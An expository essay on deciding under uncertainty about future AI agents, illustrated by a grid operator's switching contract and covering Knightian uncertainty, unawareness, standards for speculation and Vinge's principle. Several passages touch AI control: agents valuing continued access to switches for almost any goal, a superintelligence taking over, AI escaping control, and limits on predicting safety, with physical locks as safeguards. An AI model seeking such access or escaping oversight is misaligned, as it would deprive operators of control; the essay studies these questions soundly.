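# Reasoning About Future AI Agents That Cannot Yet Be Described

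## Kinds of uncertainty about an agent that does not yet exist

People already make decisions that depend on artificial agents nobody has built. A law, power station or long contract approved this year will still be in operation when systems arrive whose design, aims and abilities no one can describe today. The people who approve it must assume something about those systems, even if only that they can be ignored. Economists, philosophers and policy analysts studied decisions like these long before AI became a policy issue. Much of their work starts by distinguishing the kinds of uncertainty that "we don't know" can refer to. A method that suits one kind can be useless for another.

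Suppose an electricity grid operator has to replace its control-room software before the supplier stops maintaining it. The software is used partly to open and close the switches that route power around a fault or isolate a damaged line. Engineers give those commands now. The new contract will run for fifteen years and must specify whether software agents that appear during that time may give the commands themselves or only recommend them to an engineer. The operator has to decide this before it can inspect the agents, because it cannot keep the old software while it waits for them.

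An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses among actions according to their likely effects. A relay that cuts the current whenever it passes a set level barely qualifies, because it has only one response and never compares it with another. A program that weighs several ways of restoring power after a storm and picks one does qualify. An agent's capability is what it can bring about with the access it has. Its goal is the result its choices keep tending towards when circumstances change. If a fallen tree blocks one route and the program finds another that reconnects the same hospital, reconnecting the hospital is a good candidate for its goal. A program can have a goal in this sense without feeling or wanting anything. Two equally capable programs can have different goals, with one restoring power to the most customers and the other to the customers who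 pay most. An operator who knows only that future agents will be excellent at switching therefore cannot predict which customers they will leave without power.

### Four conditions of not knowing

The oldest of the distinctions comes from the American economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight defined risk as uncertainty that people can measure because they know what share of similar cases ends in each way. They can sometimes calculate the shares, as with a perfect die, but more often they estimate them from records, as with fires in buildings. Knight borrows the example of a champagne maker whose bottles burst at a nearly constant rate. The maker cannot predict which bottles will burst, but can treat the loss as a fixed cost, like labour. Similarly, if records show that one in a hundred circuit breakers of a certain make jams in a year, a grid operator with 1,000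 of them can expect about ten jams a year. If the failures are independent, the operator will seldom see fewer than four or more than sixteen.

Knight contrasted such cases with a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can picture how the venture may turn out and has an opinion about the chances, but the situation is "in a high degree unique", and there are too few similar ones to calculate a frequency from. Later writers call this Knightian uncertainty and usually define it by its consequence, that one can list the possible outcomes but cannot justify probabilities for them. One of Knight's own examples, an urn of red and black balls, shows the difference. Someone who knows that the urn holds three red balls for every black one faces a risk, whereas someone who knows only that it holds both colours can list the possible draws but has no grounds for any particular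 odds. Knight conceded that the second person would still have to bet as if the colours were equally likely.

Knight also blurred his own distinction in two ways that matter for agents that do not yet exist. First, he wrote that nothing is absolutely unique, so people can always find a class of comparable cases if they define similarity loosely enough. One could count how many factory extensions have succeeded, though Knight found it hard to imagine anyone acting on the figure. Second, he held that the distinction makes no difference to conduct when a person faces a single case, because people express their opinion as a probability anyway and act on it. The grid operator's board may well assign probabilities to the three outcomes it can think of: 60 per cent for shorter outages, 30 per cent for no change and 10 per cent for longer outages. These figures would rest only on the board's judgement,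 without the years of recorded jams that support the breaker figure.

Knight's manufacturer decides alone. Public decisions rarely work like that, and policy analysts have a broader term for them. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction from the American policy research institute, deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on at least one of the following:

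1. the model, meaning how the main forces in a system affect one another;
2. the probabilities of the key variables and parameters;
3. the value of the different outcomes.

Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) call these model, parameter and objective uncertainty. One of their test problems, a standard one in the field, is deciding how much pollutant a community should release into a nearby lake each year, when the polluting activity also brings in income. People might disagree about how the lake responds as the pollutant builds up, how likely a given inflow is, or how much income clean water is worth. The same kinds of disagreement can arise over the switching contract. Engineers may disagree about how agents run by neighbouring operators would affect one another across shared lines, and about how often an agent would misread a fault. People may also disagree about whether saving every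 household ten minutes outweighs losing an engineer who can explain the decision afterwards. That dispute is about values, and it could continue even after all the factual ones are settled.

All of this assumes that someone has listed the possible outcomes. Unawareness means that the list is incomplete because the people deciding have not thought of some relevant possibility. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate this in *Beyond Uncertainty*, a philosophical study of the problem, with the prickly pear, an invasive cactus in Australia. In their simplified example, a conservationist can release a moth that may eat the cactus or keep uprooting the plants by hand. She sees two possibilities: the moth eats the cactus or it does not. She has not considered that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself, and adjusting the probabilities of the two possibilities she sees would not reveal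 this third one. She has also overlooked other options, such as a targeted chemical. In the real case, in the 1920s, the moth did eradicate the cactus, but other biological controls in Australia ended badly.

People may also fail to consider a possibility because they lack the concepts to think of it. Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, when some people thought importing coal was a workable alternative. Coal's effect on the climate played no part in the decision, though Steele and Stefánsson now count it among the best reasons for the choice. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, reserves the word "unawareness" for gaps caused by missing concepts. He imagines Iggy, a member of an isolated tribe who has no concept of a kangaroo. Iggy is not unsure how far north the eastern grey kangaroo lives, nor has he suspended judgement about it, because he lacks the concepts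 needed to form the question. *Preference-Based Unawareness*, a 2013 decision theory paper on the subject, likewise treats being unable to conceive of an event as fundamentally different from not knowing whether it occurs.

Steele and Stefánsson define unawareness more broadly. For them, a person is aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further, so she can be unaware of a possibility she has forgotten as well as one she cannot conceive of. This broader definition suits decision-making because either kind of omission leaves the list of possibilities incomplete. The remedies differ, however, because a colleague or a checklist can remind someone of a forgotten possibility but cannot supply a concept that nobody has.

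*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most advanced AI systems take analysts past Knightian uncertainty into this last condition, in which they cannot even enumerate the relevant events. By contrast, when a new drug may harm the liver, doctors already know what liver damage is and how serious it can be, and they mainly need to learn how often the drug causes it. The paper sorts catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Its introduction names several harms, among them help for attackers who want biological or cyber weapons, so analysts can still study some of the possible harms even though the list is unfinished.

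### Three ways an agent can resist description

The four conditions describe the people who decide. Cases also differ in what those people cannot state about the agent, and "we can't predict it" again covers several of them.

Suppose the operator knows that an agent is designed to compare combinations of switch positions and pick the one that reconnects the most customers soonest. Only the agent's particular choices are unknown. With 40 remotely controlled switches, each open or closed, it has 2⁴⁰ combinations to choose from, about 1.1 trillion, and no engineer will guess which one it will pick after a particular storm. The operator therefore can't rely on any safeguard that requires knowing the right move in advance, but can still infer the likely result. If the agent has restored supply within an hour after 95 of its last 100 storms, the operator faces something close to Knight's risk about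 the result, despite being unable to predict the agent's moves.

The operator knows neither the design nor the goal of agents that may appear in the twelfth year of the contract. It therefore cannot infer a good result from competence, because a very capable agent with some other goal would bring about some other result just as dependably. It has no record of storms to consult either. Still, many inferences don't depend on the goal. An agent that can act only through the 40 switches cannot put them into any arrangement outside the 1.1 trillion, and it cannot reconnect a district whose only cable has snapped. Some means, such as continued access to the switches, would be useful for almost any goal. The operator also knows that the firms that build the agent will want to sell it.

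The deepest difficulty arises when an agent's options fall outside the concepts of the people judging the agent. An option can be new to everyone and still fall within those concepts. Nobody has looked at most of the 1.1 trillion switch arrangements, but an engineer could describe any of them in words she already has, so on Elliott's account she is aware of them all. She would be unaware of an option outside her concepts, as Iggy is unaware of kangaroos. No one can give a current example, because describing an option brings it within our concepts. The popular comparison of people facing advanced AI to ants facing people assumes that the AI's options lie entirely outside our concepts. An agent with a known goal that merely plans too well for anyone to follow is much less alien.

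When options lie outside anyone's concepts, nobody can complete the list or assign a probability to each missing item. The bound from the 40 switches also weakens, because it depends on the agent acting only through the switches, and an option that nobody has conceived of might let it act in another way. Statements about results are more reliable when they use terms people already have. For example, a hospital either has power or lacks it, so the operator can insist on a standby generator that starts when the supply fails and has no connection to the network, without knowing how an agent might cause the failure. This precaution does not protect against a harm that nobody yet has the terms to describe.

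People may also be able to predict that their list of possibilities will grow without knowing what will be added. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people learn to recognise the situations in which they are likely to have missed something. Philosophers call this expansion of the list awareness growth. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson understands it as an increase in a person's capacity to tell possibilities apart.

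### What forecasts, scenarios, speculation and fiction assert

Different kinds of claims about future agents can have the same wording. One example is the sentence "In 2034 an agent in control of switching cuts off a hospital to keep a factory running."

As a forecast, the sentence asserts that this will happen, or will happen with a stated probability. Events can count against it. One year without the event does not refute a 5 per cent forecast, but if half of a forecaster's many 5 per cent events happen, the forecaster's probabilities are too low. Under deep uncertainty, people may have no shared model from which to derive a probability. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that relying on predictions in such conditions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

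Someone who writes a scenario claims much less, and need only believe that the events could happen. The scenario describes those events so that people can explore them or test a decision against them. Carpenter and colleagues reprint an example from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Its data request for 2024 told insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of caesium-137 had exploded at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, with a light wind from the south-west. That date had already passed without any such bomb, so the text was clearly not a prediction. The request was this detailed because an insurer cannot work out its losses without knowing which buildings stood downwind. The probability of the attack was irrelevant to the estimate. The hospital sentence can serve the grid operator in the same way, as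 a test of whether the contract lets an engineer overrule the agent in time.

In speculation, an author argues that a conclusion follows from assumptions that evidence does not yet support. For example, if agents gain direct control of switching, and if their goal counts only the money that customers lose, then in a shortage they will cut off a hospital before a factory whose losses are larger. A critic can reject either assumption, or accept both and deny that the conclusion follows, perhaps because compensation claims would make the hospital's losses larger. Speculation is structured when its author states the assumptions and reasoning so that others can check them in this way. Carpenter and colleagues use the word somewhat differently, to mean composing detailed scenarios of harm, to which insurance underwriters then attach probabilities and losses.

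A novelist who writes the hospital sentence asserts nothing about the world, and is not mistaken if the event does not happen in 2034. Fiction can still show readers a possibility they had not considered, and they may then build a scenario on it or try to estimate its probability. The science fiction writer Frederik Pohl, whom Carpenter and colleagues quote in their epigraph, asks for something like this when he says that a good science fiction story should foresee the traffic jam and not merely the car.

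## What separates useful speculation from idle speculation

An author can state every assumption, reason correctly and still produce a speculation that helps nobody. Suppose an engineer at the grid operator with the fifteen-year switching contract warns the board about what will happen if the neighbouring operator also lets an agent give switching commands. The two agents, the engineer says, will react to each other's moves across their shared lines. As a result, a fault that would have blacked out one town will black out both networks. Neither agent exists yet. The board could ignore the claim, discuss it for an afternoon, pay for a study or change the contract. Philosophers of science give different advice about such cases, partly because they disagree about what makes a claim speculative.

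### Speculation as a gap in the evidence

According to Achinstein's *Speculation* (2018), people speculate when they introduce an assumption to explain, predict or calculate something, treat it as possibly true, and do not know that there is evidence for it. A biologist who models a population as infinite is not speculating in this sense, because she knows that no population is infinite.

Much then depends on what counts as evidence. On the Bayesian conception, a fact e is evidence for a hypothesis h if learning e raises the probability of h, or in symbols p(h|e) > p(h). Suppose the engineer gives the blackout claim a probability of 2 per cent, and raises it to 10 per cent after two simple switching programs disturb each other in a simulator. She now has evidence in the Bayesian sense and has stopped speculating. According to Schindler, in *Speculation*, a review of the book, Achinstein finds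 this too lenient. He requires that, given e, there be a probability above one half that h explains e, that e explains h, or that something else explains both. None of these can hold unless h is true, so their probability cannot exceed that of h itself, here 10 per cent. By this standard the engineer is still speculating, and will be until the blackout is more likely than not. (Achinstein prefers objective probabilities to personal ones like hers, but the arithmetic is the same.)

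Achinstein distinguishes three views of when people may speculate, and rejects them all. The conservative view is that they never should. Newton expressed it in the phrase *hypotheses non fingo*, "I feign no hypotheses", but did not keep to it himself. A board that took this view would leave future agents out of the contract, but the contract would then permit or forbid them by default, so the board would still have made a decision about them. William Whewell and Karl Popper held the moderate view that people may speculate if they then test the result. Achinstein objects that this gives no guidance about when the test must come. A review in Metapsychology mentions atomic theory, which took many centuries to yield empirical results. The grid operator cannot wait that long. The liberal view, which Achinstein associates with Paul Feyerabend, allows unconstrained speculation. But speculation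 can hold science back, and this view would give the board no reason to discuss blackouts before any other worry.

Achinstein takes a pragmatic view, in which whether a speculation is good depends on the aims and knowledge of the person who makes it and of the person who judges it. Schindler complains that Achinstein never makes the pragmatic standards clear. Schindler also thinks the definition is too broad, because it counts Newton's law of gravitation as speculation and doesn't distinguish someone who speculates from someone who hasn't read the evidence. An engineer who missed the simulator report would be speculating about blackouts, while her colleague who read it might not be. The larger problem for the board is that almost any claim about an agent in the twelfth year of the contract will count as speculation under this definition, so the label doesn't help the board choose which claims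 to pursue.

### Speculation as work

Currie (2021), in *Science & Speculation*, proposes defining speculation by its function. People put forward an ordinary hypothesis to be judged by its support, and a speculative one for what it can contribute to inquiry, which Currie calls its productivity. A speculative hypothesis may open a new line of research, serve as temporary scaffolding for an experiment or theory, prove that something is possible, or link separate bodies of knowledge. The same hypothesis can play both roles, and even a well-supported one is speculative when someone uses it for its productivity.

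On this account, the board should ask what the blackout claim is for. As a possibility proof, it needs only one simulated storm in which two agents, each doing what its owner asked, bring down both networks. How often such storms happen doesn't matter, because the proof is for someone who thinks competent agents could never do this. As scaffolding, the claim suggests running the same 1,000 storms with two agents and then with two human crews, and comparing how often a fault crosses the border. The engineers would learn something about their shared lines even if the claim were false. The claim might also link what power engineers know about spreading faults with what programmers know about software that responds to other software. Evidence does matter for that purpose, because the link is of little use if either side has its facts wrong.

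In earlier work with Sterelny, Currie called speculation idle when it cannot direct further inquiry, or when nobody uses it to set up rival scenarios and look for evidence that would favour one of them. The claim that the two agents will reach an understanding no human could ever detect is more alarming than the blackout claim, but it gives an engineer nothing to simulate, measure or look up.

Too much caution can also hold up inquiry. Currie cites Simon Fitzpatrick's criticism of Morgan's Canon, the rule that animal psychologists should prefer the simplest mental process that would explain an animal's behaviour. Fitzpatrick argues that researchers who never consider a more sophisticated process are unlikely to discover one. But people who speculate freely may only rediscover their own preconceptions. The Smithsonian displays a *Tyrannosaurus* fighting a *Triceratops*, a favourite scene in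 dinosaur art, but Currie quotes Derek Turner as saying there is no evidence that such a fight ever took place. An engineer who pictures two future AI agents as rivals may likewise be relying on a preconception.

A claim can be productive for researchers and still be a poor reason to change a contract. Currie himself worries that outsiders will mistake speculation for established results, and he concedes that scientists have few explicit standards for doing it well. As one such standard, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog suggests that the more an author has to guess about a technology's features, the more she should keep to theoretical conclusions and avoid practical recommendations. The board cannot fully follow that advice because it has to sign a contract, but it can respond to the blackout claim by paying for the simulation before it considers banning agents.

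### How an "if" turns into a "will"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) goes further and attacks a whole style of speculative ethics. He was writing mainly about nanotechnology and the enhancement of human bodies and minds, but one of his examples is the claim that if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, we need to change criminal law so that machines can be held responsible.

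1. An author begins with a development that is merely possible, such as machines that act on their own.
2. The author then names a consequence that demands attention now, such as a change in the law.
3. That demand makes sense only if the development is really coming, so the author has quietly turned an "if" into a "will".
4. Whether it is coming depends on present conditions, which the author has not examined.
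5. Ethical concern is scarce, so people who spend it on incredible futures have less for developments already under way.
6. People should therefore not accept such arguments as foresight, and should turn to the technologies in front of them.

Nordmann's example of neglect is deep brain stimulation, which was already altering patients' movements and moods while ethicists discussed machines that read thoughts. He contrasts this with global warming, where people first concluded that the trend was real or highly plausible and then looked for ways to stop it. He accepts philosophers' thought experiments, such as the brain in a vat, because nobody mistakes them for forecasts. He also argues that people cannot intelligibly imagine themselves as something other than they are, but this objection has little force against speculation about a blackout, which engineers can describe in ordinary terms.

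The third step is too strong. Suppose the board puts the chance that both operators adopt agents at 20 per cent, and the chance of a joint blackout if they do at 10 per cent. The blackout then has a 2 per cent probability, and if it would cost £50 million, the expected loss is £1 million. Equipment that reliably prevented it would be well worth buying at £200,000, even though the blackout will probably never happen. A demand on the present can therefore be reasonable while the scenario remains hypothetical. But a board that slid into treating the blackout as certain would be willing to pay up to £50 million, fifty times the expected loss.

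Rebecca Roache, who replied to Nordmann in 2008, likewise notes that cost-benefit analysis can recommend preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it is severe enough. She concludes that the focus on speculation is a distraction, and that ethicists should work on whatever is most valuable, however remote. If they refused to discuss scenarios that seemed too speculative, scientific progress would go without ethical guidance and some of the most important ethical projects would be off limits. She is arguing against Nordmann's claim about scarce concern. She sets aside the complaint that authors make remote scenarios look more likely than they are, because she does not think it is a compelling case against speculation by itself. That seems right, but sliding from "if" to "will" is still an error that authors have to avoid.

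Grunwald quotes a 2009 article in which Nordmann and Arie Rip complained that ethicists were discussing thought-reading devices and neglecting incremental developments that mattered more. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends speculation as a way for people to raise values and questions they might otherwise leave unvoiced.

What counts as incredible also changes. Nordmann criticised Nick Bostrom for arguing in 2006 that human-level AI by 2050 was important to consider because nobody could rule it out. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar reports that even Gary Marcus, an AI sceptic, expects human-level AI within two decades. Marcus could be wrong, but an ethicist can no longer dismiss the possibility Bostrom raised as too incredible to discuss.

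### Anticipation within a horizon

Lazar divides the objections to anticipating AI into moral and epistemic ones. The moral critics say that ethicists who assume AI will become powerful lend credibility to companies' marketing and neglect people whom AI is already harming. They add that ethicists who dwell on the worst outcomes offer no guidance for the more likely case that AI changes society without ending it. The epistemic critics point out that people predict social change badly. They also accuse forecasters of technological determinism, or inferring a technology's effects from its internal properties alone. For example, some early writers about the internet assumed that recommendation algorithms would trap people in echo chambers because the algorithms were capable of it.

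Lazar responds by claiming less. An ethicist can ask what hazards and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of today's AI acquired some capability within today's institutions, without predicting how the world will go overall. He calls the limit of this method the technological horizon, the boundary of the futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now about AI and society. For instance, he expects agents built on language models to push towards a further concentration of power because they would enter an economy that large platform companies dominate, though other forces may outweigh that push. The blackout claim is within the horizon as long as the agents resemble present software and the networks keep roughly their present form, but both conditions may have failed by the twelfth year of the contract.

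He thinks this work is most needed where technology is advancing fast, discoveries may be deployed quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people can still influence them. He cites research on discriminatory algorithms as a success, and credits it with keeping the harm smaller than people familiar with it might have feared. His evidence is hard to assess because people who act on a warning prevent the harm that would have confirmed it.

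Lazar says that conditional projections cannot plausibly contribute to hype. That may be true of the sentences as written, but Nordmann's complaint is about what happens to the "if" later. A headline writer can delete it, and a vivid story may make an event seem more likely to readers even if the writer never claimed it would happen. On attention, Lazar replies that only evidence could show whether work on one issue takes support from another. He is right, but neither he nor Nordmann offers measurements.

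It is harder to say whether the method extends to what Lazar calls transformative AI, which would rapidly change nearly every sector of society and have capabilities nobody can anticipate in detail. He thinks that depends on whether such AI will grow out of systems relevantly similar to today's, and whether the rest of the world will be much the same when it arrives. He expects both, though he grants that reasonable experts disagree. The most cautious approach he describes is to examine a company's own vision, for example by asking how a firm that promises a safe superintelligence would keep it under democratic control. A bolder approach is to look for assumptions behind present institutions that would no longer hold. For example, persons might not be roughly equal if some of them were programs that could copy and merge themselves. The most ambitious approach is to build a political theory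 for the new world. Lazar considers this risky, but better justified when the author traces how present institutions would turn into the new ones than when she only imagines the result.

Much published speculation is less careful. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or causes a comparable catastrophe. They found many bold claims with little support and few discussions of infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. A considerable proportion of the papers tied the loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware, which is hard to observe from outside. They apply Nordmann's criticism to this literature and want scholars to study the present conditions that any such future would require. Their search dates from September 2024 and excluded books and blogs, where they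 acknowledge much of the debate takes place, so the stronger arguments may lie outside their sample. They also say that such futures can be neither proven nor disproven. That is a fair description of claims like "AI will one day escape control", which gives no date or conditions, but an engineer could start testing the blackout claim this year.

*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) traces AI speculation to science fiction, quasi-religious hopes and the interests of the technology industry. Those origins are a reason to check a claim carefully, but they do not make it false. Grba's complaints about vagueness and missing steps are more damaging, because readers cannot check an argument if its main term changes meaning or its first step is missing. Researchers define artificial general intelligence in various ways, and Grba objects that Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might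 take over the world without explaining how such a program would come to exist.

### Standards that others can check

An author can answer many of these complaints by meeting four standards, and a critic can check each of them without first deciding whether the speculation is true. The engineer with the blackout claim could meet them like this:

| Standard | The blackout claim |
|---|---|
| State the assumptions. | Both operators let agents give commands, the shared lines stay as they are, and neither agent waits for an engineer's approval. |
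| Keep the conclusion conditional. | If those assumptions hold, faults will cross the border more often than they do under human crews. The engineer estimates the chance of the assumptions separately. |
| Name observations that would count against the claim. | In 1,000 simulated storms, faults cross the border no more often with two agents than with two human crews. |
| Give the result a use. | If faults do cross more often, the contract will make the agent wait for an engineer before it switches a shared line. If they do not, the board will drop that clause. |

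Scientists sometimes work this way already. Currie cites geologists who labelled their account of how some Philippine islands formed as speculation and named the magnetic survey that would show whether it was feasible. The standard about observations needs care, however. If the engineer wants only to prove that a joint blackout is possible, 1,000 storms without one weaken her case but do not refute it. The simulated agents are also stand-ins for future agents, so finding no joint blackout counts against the claim only for agents that behave like the simulated ones.

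Once the engineer has done this, her claim can be tested, and nobody can fairly accuse her of presenting an "if" as a "will", though she cannot stop readers from dropping the "if". A critic who suspects that she is repeating a supplier's marketing can rerun the storms. The objection about attention still applies, because the weeks she spends on the simulator take time away from circuit breakers that jam every year, and the board cannot use the four standards to decide which matters more. The worry about preconceptions also remains, since she can list only the assumptions that someone has noticed, and her simulator will leave out any route into the network that no engineer has thought of.

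## Predicting results without predicting actions

The engineer's simulator leaves out any move that no engineer has thought of, and novelists have a similar problem with characters smarter than they are. In 1966 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge published *Bookworm, Run!*, about a chimpanzee with artificially amplified intelligence. He thought the important story would be a sequel about the first amplified human, but he never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it in a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can spend a month on a plan that her character forms in a second, but she can't write down an idea that is beyond her. Vinge (1993) applied the lesson to real machines in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, where he describes science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology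 carefully and felt "an opaque wall across the future".

AI researchers later turned this difficulty into an argument, which they call Vinge's Principle. For chess, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that Ana, an amateur, could predict the exact move a stronger player would make in any position.
2. In her own games she could then work out what the stronger player would do in her place, and do it.
3. She would therefore play as well as the stronger player.
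4. But the stronger player is, by assumption, better than Ana.
5. So Ana cannot predict all of the stronger player's moves.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) traces the name to a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play and to predictors without machine aid. A reader objects there that a person could predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, by working through its program on paper. Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second. Someone who checked one position a second without sleeping would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. With that much time, the same person could also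 play as well as Deep Blue, so anyone able to predict its moves could still match its play. But the objection shows that "stronger" has to mean stronger within a given time and with given tools.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) extends the argument to superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. Yampolskiy reasons that anyone who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be just as smart. This works for decisions that anyone who knew them could carry out, but not for every kind of action. A commentator may know exactly which line a champion skier will take and still be unable to ski it. Yampolskiy claims only that nobody can predict such a system's specific actions precisely and consistently, and he accepts that people may do better than chance. Even Ana can be fairly sure that Kasparov won't make a move that lets her checkmate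 him on her next turn.

### Same forecast of the moves, different forecast of the winner

White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game. Suppose Ana knows so little about openings that she gives each move a 5 per cent chance of being Deep Blue's first. She then plays a second opponent, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random, with the probabilities Ana would assign to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. She therefore also gives each move a 5 per cent chance of being RandomBlue's first. Yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue easily.

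Both forecasts can be reasonable. Suppose a game has three critical positions where only one of 20 moves avoids defeat. Ana can't tell which move it is, so she gives each a probability of 5 per cent. Deep Blue finds the right move all three times. RandomBlue finds all three with probability 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Ana is uncertain about Deep Blue's move because she doesn't know which move is good, while RandomBlue chooses at random regardless of how good a move is.

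The rules of chess determine which moves are good, but Ana can't work out what follows from them. Soares and Fallenstein call this logical uncertainty. They compare it to knowing exactly which complicated machine is inside a box but not knowing where a ball dropped into it will come out. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows every consequence of what she believes. If Ana could reason this way and knew Deep Blue's program, she could predict its moves exactly, and RandomBlue would play the same moves as Deep Blue.

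A surprising move also means something different from each opponent. Suppose that later in the game Deep Blue gives up its queen for no reason Ana can see. Beforehand she thought there was a 2 per cent chance that this was the best move. She also thinks Deep Blue would make the move 90 per cent of the time if it were best, and 0.5 per cent of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the move is best, given that Deep Blue made it, is

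(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.005) ≈ 0.79.

The denominator, about 2.3 per cent, is Ana's forecast that Deep Blue would make this move. RandomBlue would make it with the same probability whether it was good or bad. So if RandomBlue gives up its queen, Ana should still think the move has only a 2 per cent chance of being best. She expects to lose sooner after Deep Blue's sacrifice and to win sooner after RandomBlue's.

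Researchers call Ana's position with Deep Blue Vingean uncertainty. She is unsure what a more capable agent will do but confident of the result it will bring about. She can forecast that result without looking at the board, by using the Elo system, which rates players from their past results. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, the player's expected score is

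E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

With an 800-point Elo advantage, a player's expected score per game is E = 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. That could mean 99 wins and one loss in 100 games, or 98 wins and two draws. The formula contains no information about moves.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, considers someone who thinks Kasparov is a better chess player than another grandmaster, Mr G, but who would guess the same next moves for both. He argues that the belief is still testable because it predicts that a game between them will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. A draw or a win for Mr G would count against it.

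A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, objected that coins behave the same way. Nobody can predict a single toss, but 1,000 fair tosses will produce between 469 and 531 heads about 95 per cent of the time. However, anyone who knows the probabilities for each toss can calculate that range. Ana has the same probabilities for each move by Deep Blue and RandomBlue, so to forecast the winner she also needs to know that Deep Blue picks moves in order to win. Another commenter, under the original essay, suggested a better comparison, a thermostat. It keeps a room at 20°C, although nobody can predict when it will turn on the heating without knowing the weather. Even a simple device can have predictable results and unpredictable actions if its actions depend on how far the result is from its target.

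### What the inference needs

Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns but confidently expects to arrive, because he believes that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. This kind of inference generally requires that the agent's goal is known, that the agent has shown competence in the relevant domain, and that better choices in that domain can still improve the outcome.

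Suppose Ana no longer knows Deep Blue's goal and thinks it equally likely that it is playing to win and that someone has reprogrammed it to lose. If it can lose as reliably as it can win, its expected score is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, the same as that of an evenly matched opponent. Ana still knows that the game will probably be one-sided, but not which side will win. Nick Bostrom made a similar point on a larger scale in a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence would reshape the world to fit its values, so listing the values its makers were likely to hold would give a short list of worlds that might result. This depends on the makers managing to pass on their values.

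Competence in one domain may not carry over to another. Deep Blue's chess rating is no evidence that it could restore power after a storm, and someone who drives well at home may get lost abroad. Even an agent that has reliably restored power after storms on a flat coastal network may do much worse when ice brings down lines in the mountains.

The domain also has to leave room for greater skill to improve results. Any careful adult can learn to force a draw at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligent opponent could do no better against her than another careful adult could. Its moves would be easier to predict, because it would have to choose among the few that avoid losing. If only one intact cable can reconnect a district, an engineer knows which cable a competent agent will use. In an honest game of roulette, skill makes no difference, since no choice of number improves the odds.

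An agent that may appear in the twelfth year of the grid operator's contract has no rating yet, and its goal may be unknown. Suppose the board sees a 70 per cent chance that the agent's goal will be to reconnect as many customers as possible, an 80 per cent chance that an agent with this goal will be competent on the operator's network, and a 95 per cent chance that a competent agent with this goal will restore supply within an hour. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 53 per cent. If competence and success were both certain, the figure would rise only to 70 per cent, because greater capability doesn't remove the doubt about the goal.

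Even without grounds for the 70 per cent, the board can still draw some conclusions. Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, argues that people can use the laws of physics to rule out some futures. Yampolskiy repeats another example from Arbital, in which people who find a giant alien machine with superconducting cables could infer that the cables were an efficient way to carry electricity, without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for. Such inferences concern whole classes of agents, because many goals require the same means and some limits, such as chaos, apply to every agent.

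### A claimed paradox about safety

In an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that unpredictability may make advanced AI inherently unsafe. To make a system safe, someone has to predict whether running it will lead to acceptable outcomes, for example ones in which humanity survives. But the more intelligent a system is, the harder it is for less intelligent people to predict. Prediction would then fail for the very systems where it mattered most. They support this claim with what they call the self-prediction argument:

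1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty, because it has to weigh the reasons to find out what it will decide.
2. A procedure for predicting whether a system is safe would have to be simpler than the system, so a sufficiently intelligent system could run the procedure on itself.
3. The system would then know with certainty, before deliberating, whether it would decide to do something harmful.
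4. This contradicts the first premise, so no such procedure can exist.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that the argument applies only to certainty. People can often predict their own decisions with high confidence, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. The argument also doesn't cover safeguards that work whatever the system decides. Suppose a mechanical lock prevents anyone from opening the switch that supplies a hospital, and the agent can act only through the switches. The agent can then be certain that it won't cut off the hospital by opening that switch, even though it can't predict its own deliberation.

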